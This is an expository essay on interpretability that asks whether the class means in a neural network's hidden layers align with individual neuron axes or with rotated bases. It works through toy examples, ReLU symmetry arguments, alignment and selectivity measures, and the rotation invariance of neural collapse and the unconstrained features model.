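# Do Class Means in a Neural Network Align with Individual Neurons or with Another Basis?

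## Class means, neurons and the choice of basis

A neural network that classifies images passes each image through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer outputs a number, and the list of these numbers is the layer's *activation vector* for that image. The *class mean* is the average of the activation vectors over all images of one class. It is a vector in a space with one dimension per neuron. The class mean for "cat" might point along one neuron's axis, in which case only that neuron has a nonzero average activation on cat images. It might instead spread over a handful of neurons, or point in a direction that no small set of neurons is enough to describe.

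The question comes up in interpretability research, which tries to explain what the internal parts of a trained network compute, because much of that research examines networks one neuron at a time. Few researchers have measured the angle between class means and neuron axes. Most of the relevant evidence concerns either the activation vectors of single inputs or *features*, which are properties of the input that a network represents (a curve, a colour, a dog's snout). Applying this evidence to class means requires further argument.

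### A classifier with three classes and four neurons

A small classifier for photographs of cats, dogs and trucks might have four neurons in its last hidden layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, its *pre-activation*, and then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If one dog photograph yields the pre-activations (4, 3, 5, −2), its activation vector is (4, 3, 5, 0). A second dog photograph has the activation vector (2, 3, 1, 6). If these are the only dogs in the training set, the class mean for "dog" is the average of the two vectors, (3, 3, 3, 3). Neuron 4 outputs 0 for the first photograph but has a value of 3 in the mean, so a class mean can look quite unlike the vectors it averages.

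A *neuron axis* is the direction along which only one neuron's output changes. In a layer with four neurons, the axis of neuron 1 is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the four axes together form the layer's *standard basis*. For example, a class mean of (6, 0, 0, 0) for "cat" lies exactly on the axis of neuron 1, while a mean of (0, 0, 3, 3) for "truck" lies halfway between the axes of neurons 3 and 4. A mean for "dog" with four equal positive entries is at 60 degrees to all four axes.

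The last step is a *linear readout*. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, write it as Wh + b: the network multiplies the activation vector h by a weight matrix W, adds a list of constants b, and outputs the class with the largest score. In this example, b is zero and the weights are (1, −1, 0, 0) for "cat", (0, 2, 0, 0) for "dog" and (−1, −1, 1, 1) for "truck". The cat mean then scores 6 for cat, 0 for dog and −6 for truck. The other two means also score highest for their own class. The weights for "dog" use only neuron 2, although the dog mean has equal entries on all four neurons. A class's mean and its readout weights are different vectors, and their definitions don't require them to point in the same direction.

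Most of the literature also uses the *global mean*, which is the average of all the class means, here (3, 1, 2, 2). A *centred class mean* is a class mean minus the global mean. Centring gives (3, −1, −2, −2) for cat, (0, 2, 1, 1) for dog and (−3, −1, 1, 1) for truck. Papyan and colleagues work with these centred vectors and call them "class means" for brevity. That shorthand is harmless for their purposes but risky for this question, because centring can change whether a class mean aligns with a neuron. The raw cat mean lies on a neuron axis, but the centred cat mean has non-zero entries on all four neurons and makes an angle of 45 degrees with that axis. Somebody could therefore truthfully report alignment for the raw vectors and no alignment for the centred ones, using the same network and photographs.

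### The same means in a rotated basis

The standard basis is only one way of writing these arrows down. Any four perpendicular directions of length 1 will do as well, for instance:

- (½, ½, ½, ½)
- (½, −½, ½, −½)
- (½, ½, −½, −½)
- (½, −½, −½, ½)

We get each of a vector's new coordinates by multiplying the vector entry by entry with one of the new basis directions and adding up the products. This change of orthonormal basis is called a *rotation*.

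| Class | Mean in the standard basis | Mean in the rotated basis | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (6, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 3, 3, 3) | 6 |
| Dog | (3, 3, 3, 3) | (6, 0, 0, 0) | 6 |
| Truck | (0, 0, 3, 3) | (3, 0, −3, 0) | 4.24 |

The class means have the same lengths in both bases, and the angles between them are also the same: 60 degrees between cat and dog, 45 between dog and truck, and 90 between cat and truck. But in the standard basis the cat mean has one nonzero coordinate and the dog mean has four, while in the rotated basis the cat mean has four and the dog mean has one.

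Measurements based only on lengths and angles therefore cannot determine whether class means lie along neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) makes the same point about comparisons between networks. It contrasts the convergent basis hypothesis, that separately trained networks arrive at matching neurons, with the arbitrary basis hypothesis, that they arrive at the same subspaces with arbitrarily rotated axes. A measure that ignores rotations gives the same value in either case, so the test has to be sensitive to rotation. This limits what one can infer from neural collapse, a regularity in class means that researchers describe largely in terms of lengths and angles.

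### Rotating the network instead of the description

So far the rotation has changed only the coordinates we use. A more interesting test is to build the rotation into the network and check whether its outputs change.

Between two linear maps they do. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the simplest case, a two-layer network with no nonlinearity, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Multiply the hidden activations W₁x by any rotation matrix O, and multiply the next layer's weights by its inverse. The result is

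f(x) = W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x,

since O⁻¹O cancels. In the example, remove the ReLU and feed the weighted sums straight to the readout. Suppose that no cat photograph has a negative pre-activation, so that the cat mean stays at (6, 0, 0, 0) without the ReLU. Rotating the hidden layer as in the table and counter-rotating the readout changes the weights to (0, 1, 0, 1) for cat, (1, −1, 1, −1) for dog and (0, 0, −2, 0) for truck. The rotated cat mean (3, 3, 3, 3) again scores 6, 0 and −6. The two networks give identical outputs for every possible photograph, and therefore identical training loss. One has its cat mean on a single neuron, and the other has it spread evenly over all four. In a purely linear layer, then, the position of a class mean relative to the neurons has no effect on what the network computes.

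*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the argument with an arbitrary invertible matrix M instead of a rotation. Its example is word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent words. It concludes that there is no reason to expect one coordinate of an embedding to differ from any other direction.

With the ReLU back in place, the original and rotated networks can classify the same image differently. Suppose a truck photograph has pre-activations (0, 0, 3, 3) in the original network. The ReLU doesn't change these numbers, and the readout correctly outputs "truck". In the rotated network the pre-activations are (3, 0, −3, 0). The ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, which leaves (3, 0, 0, 0). The counter-rotated weights then give 0 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck, so the rotated network outputs "dog".

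Better readout weights could correct the output for this one photograph, but not in general. A second photograph with pre-activations (1, 1, 2, 2) becomes (3, 0, −1, 0) after the rotation and (3, 0, 0, 0) after the ReLU, which is the same vector as for the first photograph. The two photographs had different activation vectors in the original network, but no later layer of the rotated network can separate them.

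Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out exactly which changes an elementwise nonlinearity tolerates, "elementwise" meaning that the function acts on each neuron separately. They looked for invertible matrices A such that applying A before the nonlinearity σ has the same effect as applying some other invertible matrix B after it:

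σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

If σ is the identity, so that the layer is linear, every invertible matrix qualifies. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, only permutations do. For ReLU, the qualifying matrices are permutations combined with positive rescalings, so one can reorder the neurons and rescale each of them if the next layer compensates, but one cannot mix them. They also proved that, conversely, if all these permitted changes for ReLU map a finite set of rays onto itself, every ray in the set lies along a neuron axis, in the positive or negative direction. The neuron axes can therefore be recovered from the symmetries of ReLU alone.

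Retraining the later layers did not fully compensate for a rotation either, at least in the image classifier that Brown and colleagues tested. They randomly rotated the pre-activations of a layer, froze that layer and retrained the layers after it, and accuracy still fell significantly. This result, like the algebra of Godfrey and colleagues, concerns whole layers of activations, and neither group measured the directions of the class means.

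An activation function affects the choice of basis only if the inputs make use of its nonlinearity. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, count the axis of a ReLU neuron as "used" only if the task's inputs push its pre-activation across zero and the next layer gives its output some non-zero weight. A neuron whose pre-activation is positive for every input behaves like a linear unit, so the neighbouring linear maps can absorb it.

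The other qualification concerns the last hidden layer, where researchers usually measure class means. In the example and in many real classifiers, this layer has a ReLU before it but only the linear readout after it. Rotating the activations after the ReLU and counter-rotating W leaves the scores unchanged, so the readout doesn't explain why class means would align with neuron axes. If they do align, the cause must be the preceding nonlinearity or the training procedure.

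### Encoding a class, lying on an axis, having special axes

A *privileged basis* is a basis that the architecture or the training treats differently from its rotations. Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in roughly this sense, for cases where something about the layer, such as an activation function, "breaks the symmetry" between the basis directions and all the others. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) defines a privileged basis more generally, as a set of directions around which some function in the network makes the space uneven, and treats the standard basis as one common example.

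With this term in hand, three questions come apart that discussions of "cat neurons" often merge.

The choice of basis does not affect whether a direction encodes the class. In the example, activation vectors have a large component along the dog mean when the photograph shows a dog, and that component is the same number in every basis.

That direction is a neuron axis for cat, but not for dog or truck. Whether it is one depends entirely on which basis belongs to the actual neurons, and this can differ between classes within one layer. Alignment with a neuron axis also comes in degrees, which need their own measures.

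The network treats the neuron axes specially when the layer's ReLU is in place and in use, but not when the ReLU is removed. This is a property of the layer, so it is the same for all classes.

A layer can have a privileged basis without its class means aligning with that basis. The dog mean, for example, is as far from the nearest neuron axis as a vector of non-negative numbers in four dimensions can be, even though the layer's axes are privileged. Elhage and colleagues write that a privileged basis does not guarantee that features align with it, and is only "a minimal condition for the question to even make sense". *The Spotlight Resonance Method* adds that activations may also *anti-align*, that is, avoid the privileged directions. Conversely, a class mean in a linear layer might happen to fall on a neuron axis. This would be a coincidence of the starting weights or a by-product of the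 training method, since an equivalent network exists in which the mean falls somewhere else.

### What is at stake for someone reading neurons

Suppose a researcher inspects the example one neuron at a time. Neuron 1 has an average response of 6 to cats, 3 to dogs and 0 to trucks, so "cat, and to some extent dog" is a fair label. Neuron 2 averages 3 for dogs and 0 for the other two classes, so the researcher might label it "dog". That label is correct, but dogs activate the other three neurons just as strongly on average, and someone who took neuron 2 for the whole class would miss most of the dog mean. More generally, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) states that analysing individual neurons will not be illuminating if a network stores information in subspaces that do not line up with the basis. Many neurons in real networks are *polysemantic*, meaning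 they respond to several unrelated things, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how this has moved the field towards using directions in activation space as its unit of analysis.

Some work still favors studying individual neurons. Godfrey and colleagues speculate that the symmetries of ReLU may justify the practice of studying neurons rather than arbitrary combinations of them, but only in layers with suitable activation functions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that tracing a language model's computations through individual neurons worked as well as tracing them through learned directions, at equal sparsity. That finding concerns the parts that matter for a computation and does not involve class means.

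Much of this restates an older contrast between local and distributed representations. In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart called a representation *local* if it uses one computing element for each entity. In a *distributed* representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. A well-known example of a local code in neuroscience is the "grandmother cell", which responds only to one's grandmother. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) recounts that the idea began as a joke, and that the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

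By this standard, even neuron 1 in the example is not a local code for "cat", since it is also part of the pattern for "dog". If the class mean for "cat" lies on a neuron's axis, the average cat excites only that neuron, but other classes may excite it too.

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, describes a sense of "distributed" that he considers trivial, in which the code is simply a rotated version of one that nobody would call distributed. He sets it aside because the rotation leaves the geometry unchanged. But the rotation does determine whether someone should read the neurons or look for other directions.

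## Four meanings of alignment with neurons, and how to measure them

The claim that class means align with neurons might mean that each class has one neuron to itself, or only that no neuron responds to two classes, or that each class activates its own combination of shared neurons. Someone who denies the claim might still believe that the class means would look simple in some other basis. The table gives class means for each of these four arrangements in a layer of eight neurons, with the same three classes as before.

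| Code | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-neuron | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Group | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Combination | (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Rotated | (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) | (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) |

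Stacking the three vectors from one line of the table gives a class-mean matrix, with one row per class and one column per neuron. The entries are all 0, 1 or −1 because the measures below ignore a vector's length.

In the combination code, neurons 1 and 4 respond to cats and dogs, neurons 2 and 5 to cats and trucks, and neurons 3 and 6 to dogs and trucks, so identifying a class takes the set of active neurons rather than any single one. In the rotated code, every neuron has a nonzero mean for every class. The three means are still perpendicular and equally long, so some rotation puts each on its own coordinate axis, with a single nonzero entry of 2.83. A ReLU layer couldn't produce the negative entries, but it could produce the same vectors with 2 added to every entry. After the rotation, each class would have two nonzero coordinates, one of its own and one that all classes share.

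van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, read such matrices column by column. They define a neuron's code as the subset of classes that activate it, so a neuron with the code 1-1-0 responds to the first two of three classes. They trained small fully connected networks on an artificial three-class task and looked at the activations on all training inputs, sorted by class, which is close to looking at class means. With a sigmoidal activation function most neurons had the codes 1-1-0, 1-0-1 or 0-1-1, as in the combination code above. When they lowered the target output for the wrong classes from 0.5 to 0.1, neurons with a single class appeared alongside neurons with two. So one layer can mix these arrangements. Their ReLU networks had three strongly active neurons, one for each class, while the other neurons barely distinguished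 the classes. Their training procedure was unusual, though. They added noise throughout and strengthened a penalty on the readout weights as the data set grew, which they say is not common practice.

### Why "aligned" and "not aligned" are poor labels

The two labels work well enough for the one-neuron code and the rotated code. In the group code, each class mean is at 45 degrees to its two nearest neuron axes, so a strict test would return "not aligned". But a researcher who examined this layer neuron by neuron would correctly label each of the six active neurons with exactly one class. The "not aligned" result would lead that researcher to look for a better basis, which could only merge pairs of neurons that already respond to the same class.

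The combination code has no neuron just for cats, so calling it "aligned" is misleading. "Not aligned" is also misleading, because it suggests that the neuron axes are arbitrary coordinates, when almost any rotation would destroy the pattern of zeros that makes this code easy to read. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky likewise observe that a rotation would hide a structure that is otherwise immediately visible in their networks. The shared neurons may also represent features that the classes have in common, so a neuron for cats and dogs could be responding to fur. Olah discusses a code of this type in which some neurons represent colours and others shapes, so that a green square activates one neuron of each kind.

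In the rotated code, every class has the same support (the set of neurons on which its mean is not zero), so the classes differ only in the signs and sizes of the entries. *Combinatorial neural codes from a mathematical coding theory perspective* (2012) defines a code as a set of subsets of neurons, with each subset standing for a stimulus. Under that definition, the rotated code has only one subset, all eight neurons, and can't distinguish the classes. It superficially resembles the combination code because neuron 2 has a positive mean for cats and dogs, and neuron 3 for cats and trucks.

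Neurons that respond to several classes also don't imply *superposition*, in which a layer uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has neurons. The rotated code has only three directions in eight neurons, so they don't need to overlap. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists orthogonal features that aren't aligned with the neuron axes as one of several ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition, but offers no concrete demonstration of this in a real model.

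### Four measures

The most direct measure is the largest cosine between a class mean μ and any neuron axis:

c(μ) = maxᵢ |μᵢ| / √(Σᵢ μᵢ²)

Suppose the mean has a positive entry a on each of m neurons and zero on the rest. Its length is a√m, so its cosine with each of those neurons' axes is 1/√m.

The *participation ratio* estimates how many neurons contribute to the vector:

P(μ) = (Σᵢ μᵢ²)² / Σᵢ μᵢ⁴

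The participation ratio is m for a mean spread evenly over m neurons. *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (2024) uses it to count the neurons that take part in a particular direction of activity. A second quantity has the same name. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) applies the formula to the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, instead of a vector's entries, to estimate how many dimensions the activations fill. Rotations don't change those eigenvalues. This second participation ratio is 2 for all four codes in the table when computed from the class means, so it isn't useful here.

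To find out whether classes share neurons, one can compare their supports. For two classes with supports S and T, the overlap is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either:

J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

The *class selectivity index* belongs to a neuron and not to a class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, define it as

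selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max),

where μ_max is the neuron's mean activation for its preferred class and μ_−max is its mean activation across all the other classes. It is 1 if the neuron is active for one class only and 0 if its average activity is the same for every class.

| Code | Largest cosine | Participation ratio | Overlap of supports | Selectivity of active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
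| One-neuron | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group | 0.707 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Combination | 0.5 | 4 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Rotated | 0.354 | 8 | 1 | 0, 1 or undefined |

None of these measures is enough on its own. Selectivity is 1 for both the one-neuron code and the group code. The largest cosine separates those two, but it can be the same for the group code and a combination code. Without neurons 4 to 6, which are duplicates, each class in the combination code would have two active neurons, a largest cosine of 0.707 and a participation ratio of 2, as in the group code. Only the overlap and the selectivity would then show that the classes share neurons.

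Overlap is hard to measure in practice because averages over many images are rarely exactly zero. For example, if a class mean has an entry of 1 on one neuron and 0.05 on each of 400 others, its largest cosine is 0.707 and its participation ratio is about 4, but its support has 401 neurons. A threshold of 0.1 would reduce the support to one neuron. Anyone who reports overlaps should therefore also report the threshold.

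### Reading the selectivity index

The formula assumes non-negative activations. In the rotated code, neuron 2 has the means 1, 1 and −1. Its preferred class scores 1 and the other two average 0, so the index is 1, the score for perfect selectivity, even though the neuron responds equally to cats and dogs. For neuron 4, with means 1, −1 and −1, the denominator is zero. Adding 2 to every entry removes these problems and gives index values between 0 and 0.5. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) computes the index after the nonlinearity and adds 10⁻⁷ to the denominator so that a neuron that never fires gets a score of 0.

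Selectivity depends strongly on the number of classes. If a neuron is equally active for q classes out of K and inactive for the rest, the formula reduces to (K − q)/(K + q − 2). A neuron that responds equally to two classes has a selectivity of 0.333 when there are three classes and 0.998 when there are a thousand. With a thousand classes, a neuron that responds equally to a hundred of them still has a selectivity of 0.82. So average selectivity on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that usually has 1,000 classes, can be high even when many neurons each respond to several classes. Morcos and colleagues point out the opposite weakness, that a neuron with a little information about every class gets a low score.

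*Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) defines a different index with the same name. It takes the N images that activate a neuron most and finds M, the smallest number of classes that accounts for a chosen share of their activation. The index is (N − M)/(N − 1). In the paper's experiments, N was 100 and the share was 100%. If the top 100 images for neuron 1 of the combination code were all cats and dogs, its index would be 0.99 under this definition and 0.333 under the other.

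An index built from class means doesn't show how a neuron responds to individual images. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, give the example of a neuron in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The neuron had a selectivity of 0.92 for monarch butterflies on a close variant of the Morcos index, but 72 of the butterfly photographs didn't activate it at all. The paper also applies a much stricter standard, which calls a neuron *localist* for a class only if every image of that class activates it more strongly than any image of another class. A class mean can lie on a neuron axis without that neuron being localist, since the mean can be the same whether all cats activate the neuron moderately or half of them activate it strongly.

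### How much alignment chance produces

A cosine of 0.3 with a neuron axis could easily arise by chance in a small layer, but would be unlikely to in a large one. The entries of a random unit vector in N dimensions behave much like independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/N. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) makes this comparison for its own participation ratios. With 512 neurons, each entry has a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044, and the largest absolute entry is typically about 3.2 times that. A random direction's largest absolute cosine with the neuron axes is therefore about 0.14. Its participation ratio is about N/3, or 171, because the fourth moment of a Gaussian is three times its squared variance.

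In eight dimensions, roughly a quarter of random directions have a largest cosine above 0.707, so a single class mean from the group code is no evidence of alignment by this measure. The combination and rotated codes are further from the nearest axis than most random directions are.

In a large layer, the largest cosine can also fail to distinguish a group code from a random direction. Suppose each of ten classes has its own group of 50 neurons in a layer of 512. The largest cosine is 1/√50, or 0.14, the same as for a random direction. But the participation ratio is 50, well below the 171 expected for a random direction, and the supports don't overlap, which would be practically impossible for random directions.

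### What centring changes

The chance level also assumes that all neurons are alike, but in a real layer one neuron might be strongly active for every image. If the means for cat, dog and truck are (9, 1, 0, 0), (9, 0, 1, 0) and (9, 0, 0, 1), all three have a cosine of 0.99 with the axis of neuron 1, which carries no information about the class. Subtracting the global mean removes this shared part, and each class then has its largest cosine with the neuron that distinguishes it.

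But centring also lowers that cosine. Take K classes with one neuron each and means of length 1. The centred mean has the entry 1 − 1/K on its own neuron and −1/K on the other K − 1. Its squared length is

(1 − 1/K)² + (K − 1)/K² = 1 − 1/K,

so its cosine with its own neuron axis is (1 − 1/K)/√(1 − 1/K) = √(1 − 1/K). For K = 3 the cosine falls from 1 to 0.816, for K = 10 to 0.949, and for K = 1,000 to 0.9995. A centred cosine of 0.8 is thus nearly perfect alignment in a three-class problem and a clear departure from it in a thousand-class one.

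For the other codes in the table, centring removes the differences that the measures were supposed to detect. The largest absolute cosine becomes 0.577 and the participation ratio becomes 4 for the group, combination and rotated codes. A centred mean has two large positive entries and four small negative ones in the group code, and the signs are reversed in the combination code, so keeping the sign of the cosine would tell these two apart. Overlap of supports and selectivity need the raw means, since centring makes zero entries nonzero and creates negative numbers. It makes sense to report both raw and centred values, because centred values alone do not show which of these codes a network uses.

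### When a learned basis is more than a relabelling

If the class means score low on all these measures, a researcher might conclude that they align with a *learned basis*, a set of directions other than the neuron axes, found from a trained network's activations or weights. This basis could be the class means themselves, the principal components (the perpendicular directions of greatest variance), or the independent components (directions along which the activations vary as independently as possible). A more recent candidate is the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct activations as sparse sums of learned directions.

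If the basis can be built from the class means, the claim that they align with it is trivially true, because any K linearly independent vectors are a basis of the space they span. In the basis made up of the cat, dog and truck means, the cat mean is (1, 0, 0) and the dog mean is (0, 1, 0), whatever the network does. Ten random vectors in a layer of 512 neurons would pass the same test. Requiring the basis to be a rotation of the neuron axes doesn't solve the problem, because whenever class means are perpendicular, some rotation puts each of them on its own axis. A simple code after rotation is therefore not a finding about the network unless the basis also meets some criterion that its construction didn't guarantee.

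One such criterion is sparsity, measured on single activation vectors and not on the means used to build the basis. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, explain why sparsity can single out a basis. Principal components identify a subspace, but if the data are Gaussian, every rotation within that subspace fits equally well. (For the four codes above, the centred class means are equally long and 120 degrees apart, so every direction in their plane has the same variance and their principal components don't pick out a basis.) Among distributions with independent coordinates, only the Gaussian looks the same after every rotation. If the underlying coordinates are independent and far from Gaussian, for instance because they are mostly zero, a method can recover them up to order and sign. In a collection of 300,000 newspaper articles, the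 principal components were not sparse, but became approximately sparse after a suitable rotation.

Class membership doesn't quite satisfy the independence assumption, because an image in the cat class can't also be in the truck class. The argument applies more easily to features. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) argues that classifiers recover the underlying variables of their data only up to a linear transformation, and that sparsity is the extra assumption needed to identify individual directions.

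Another criterion is recurrence, meaning that a second training run should find the same directions. SAE dictionaries often fail this test. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 reappeared when the random seed changed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of matching directions was 91.8% for dictionaries of 512 directions and 54.5% for dictionaries of 32,768. A direction that doesn't recur may still belong to a subspace that does, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) showed in a synthetic model whose true features were known. These results are about features in general. Class means would pass a naive version of the test automatically, because they can be computed for any classifier. A meaningful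 test would require some further property to recur, such as sparse single activations in the basis the class means define.

The remaining criterion is causal effect. If a direction matters to the network, removing the activations' component along it should change the output more than removing a random component of the same size. Morcos and colleagues tested individual neurons in a similar way, by setting their activity to zero and measuring the drop in accuracy. A researcher can do the same to a learned direction, but needs to compare it with the neuron axes as well as with random directions. Otherwise a large effect would show only that the direction carries class information, which a class mean almost always does.

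## Neural collapse fixes the angles between class means, not their orientation

Most measurements of class means come from research on *neural collapse*, whose standard measures use lengths and angles without reference to the neuron axes. Neural collapse appears in the last hidden layer when training continues long after a classifier gets every training image right. The activation vectors of each class converge to their class mean, and the centred class means become equal in length and separated by equal angles. This arrangement can have any orientation, so it does not require a separate neuron for each class.

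### Four properties

Papyan and colleagues, who described the phenomenon in 2020, call this late period the *terminal phase of training*. It begins when the training error reaches zero, while the loss is still falling. With K classes, let μ_k be the mean of class k, μ_G the global mean, and m_k = μ_k − μ_G the centred class mean. As training continues, four things happen:

- NC1, variability collapse: Σ_W → 0, where Σ_W is the average of (h − μ_k)(h − μ_k)ᵀ over all training images, h being an image's activation vector and k its class.
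- NC2, convergence to a simplex ETF: ‖m_j‖ − ‖m_k‖ → 0 for all classes, and cos(m_j, m_k) → −1/(K − 1) for all pairs of different classes.
- NC3, self-duality: Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0, where M has the centred class means as its columns. The readout weights for each class become parallel to its centred mean.
- NC4, nearest class mean: the class with the largest score w_k·h + b_k becomes the class whose mean is closest to h.

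NC2 describes an arrangement called a *simplex equiangular tight frame* (simplex ETF). For three classes, it consists of three arrows in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. For four classes, the arrows point from the center of a regular tetrahedron to its corners. The angle between any two arrows is 96.4 degrees with ten classes and barely more than 90 with a thousand.

The value −1/(K − 1) follows from the centring, which makes the class means add up to zero. If they all have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c, which is zero only if c = −1/(K − 1). So the substantive claims in NC2 are that the lengths are equal and the angles are equal, and the widest possible separation follows from these.

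Papyan and colleagues define a simplex ETF so that it can have any orientation. They write it as M = αUM\*, where M\* is a standard simplex ETF, α is a scale factor, and U is a matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 that places the frame in the layer's activation space. NC2 does not constrain U, which determines whether the class means lie near neuron axes.

### What the 2020 experiments measured

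Papyan and colleagues trained three families of image classifiers (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they tried 10 or 25 learning rates and kept the network with the lowest final test error. They trained 480 networks in total, each for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the training data). At selected epochs, they ran the training images through the network and calculated the means and covariances of the last-layer activations. They then plotted six quantities against training time.

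| Property | Quantity plotted | Why a rotation doesn't change it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal lengths (NC2) | Standard deviation of the lengths of the centred means, divided by their average | Rotations keep lengths |
| Equal angles (NC2) | Standard deviation of the cosines between pairs of centred means | Rotations keep angles |
| Widest separation (NC2) | Average distance of those cosines from −1/(K − 1) | Rotations keep angles |
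| Self-duality (NC3) | Squared distance between Wᵀ/‖W‖ and M/‖M‖ | Both matrices rotate together |
| Variability (NC1) | Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K | The rotation cancels inside the trace |
| Nearest class mean (NC4) | Share of test images on which the readout and the nearest class mean disagree | Scores and distances stay the same |

Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and † denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix on the directions where it isn't zero. Rotating the activations by R changes Σ_W to RΣ_WRᵀ and Σ_B† to RΣ_B†Rᵀ. The inner RᵀR cancels in their product, leaving RΣ_WΣ_B†Rᵀ, which has the same trace as Σ_WΣ_B†. The last column of the table applies when the readout weights rotate with the activations, as in the three-class example at the start.

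All six quantities fell during training, and they continued to fall after the training error had effectively reached zero. This is strong evidence about the shape of the class means, and NC1 and NC4 add evidence about single activation vectors. But the plots would have looked the same if every class mean had been on a neuron axis, or if none had been anywhere near one. Even the paper's opening illustration, which shows three CIFAR-10 classes collapsing in a VGG network, has no neuron axes in it, because Papyan and colleagues rotated and rescaled the activations to draw it in three dimensions. (CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.)

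The centred means of the four codes compared earlier all satisfy NC2 exactly. If every image's activation vector also equalled its class mean, and the readout weights were proportional to the centred means, the one-neuron code and the rotated code would both show perfect neural collapse.

The readout weights don't fix the orientation either. Papyan and colleagues proved that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 if the readout is the best one for the given activations. The weights then point in the same directions as the class means, whatever those directions are.

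*Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) uses similar measures, none of which depends on the choice of basis. It replaces the NC1 quantity with a simpler ratio, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), and measures NC2 and NC3 with cosines between class means and between means and weights. It also tracks the average length of the activation vectors.

### The unconstrained features model

Measurements of neural collapse ignore orientation, but observing collapse would still be indirect evidence for alignment if the theory of why networks collapse predicted class means along neuron axes. The usual theory is the *unconstrained features model*, which optimises the last-layer activations directly, as if the earlier layers could produce any vectors.

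Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, analyse a version close to ordinary training. Let H be the matrix whose columns are the activation vectors of all training images. The model minimises

f(W, H, b) = L(WH + b) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²,

where L is the average *cross-entropy*, a loss that is small when the correct class has by far the largest score, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty on W is ordinary weight decay. In practice nobody penalises H directly, but Zhu and colleagues argue that weight decay in the earlier layers has a similar effect, since it limits how large the activations can become.

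They proved that if the classes have equally many images and the layer has at least as many neurons as there are classes, every global minimum of f is a collapsed solution. In such a solution, all activation vectors of a class are identical, the class means form a simplex ETF, and the readout weights are parallel to them. If there are more neurons than classes, f also has no other local minima where training could get stuck. Language models often fall outside the theorem because they have a class for each possible next token, which is often more classes than the layer has neurons. In experiments with a ResNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10, three quite different optimisers all led to collapse.

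### Why every rotation of an optimum is an optimum

Let R be any rotation of the activation space, so RᵀR is the identity matrix. We can replace H with RH and W with WRᵀ, and leave b unchanged.

1. The rotation cancels in the scores, as in the two-layer linear network: (WRᵀ)(RH) + b = WH + b. The cross-entropy therefore stays the same.
2. The penalty on the activations uses ‖RH‖² = Tr(HᵀRᵀRH) = Tr(HᵀH) = ‖H‖², which is the old value.
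3. The penalty on the weights uses ‖WRᵀ‖² = Tr(WRᵀRWᵀ) = Tr(WWᵀ) = ‖W‖², also the old value.
4. The penalty on b doesn't involve R.

Hence f(WRᵀ, RH, b) = f(W, H, b). If (W, H, b) minimizes f, then so does (WRᵀ, RH, b), whatever R is. Zhu and colleagues' theorem therefore describes the optimum only up to scaling and rotation.

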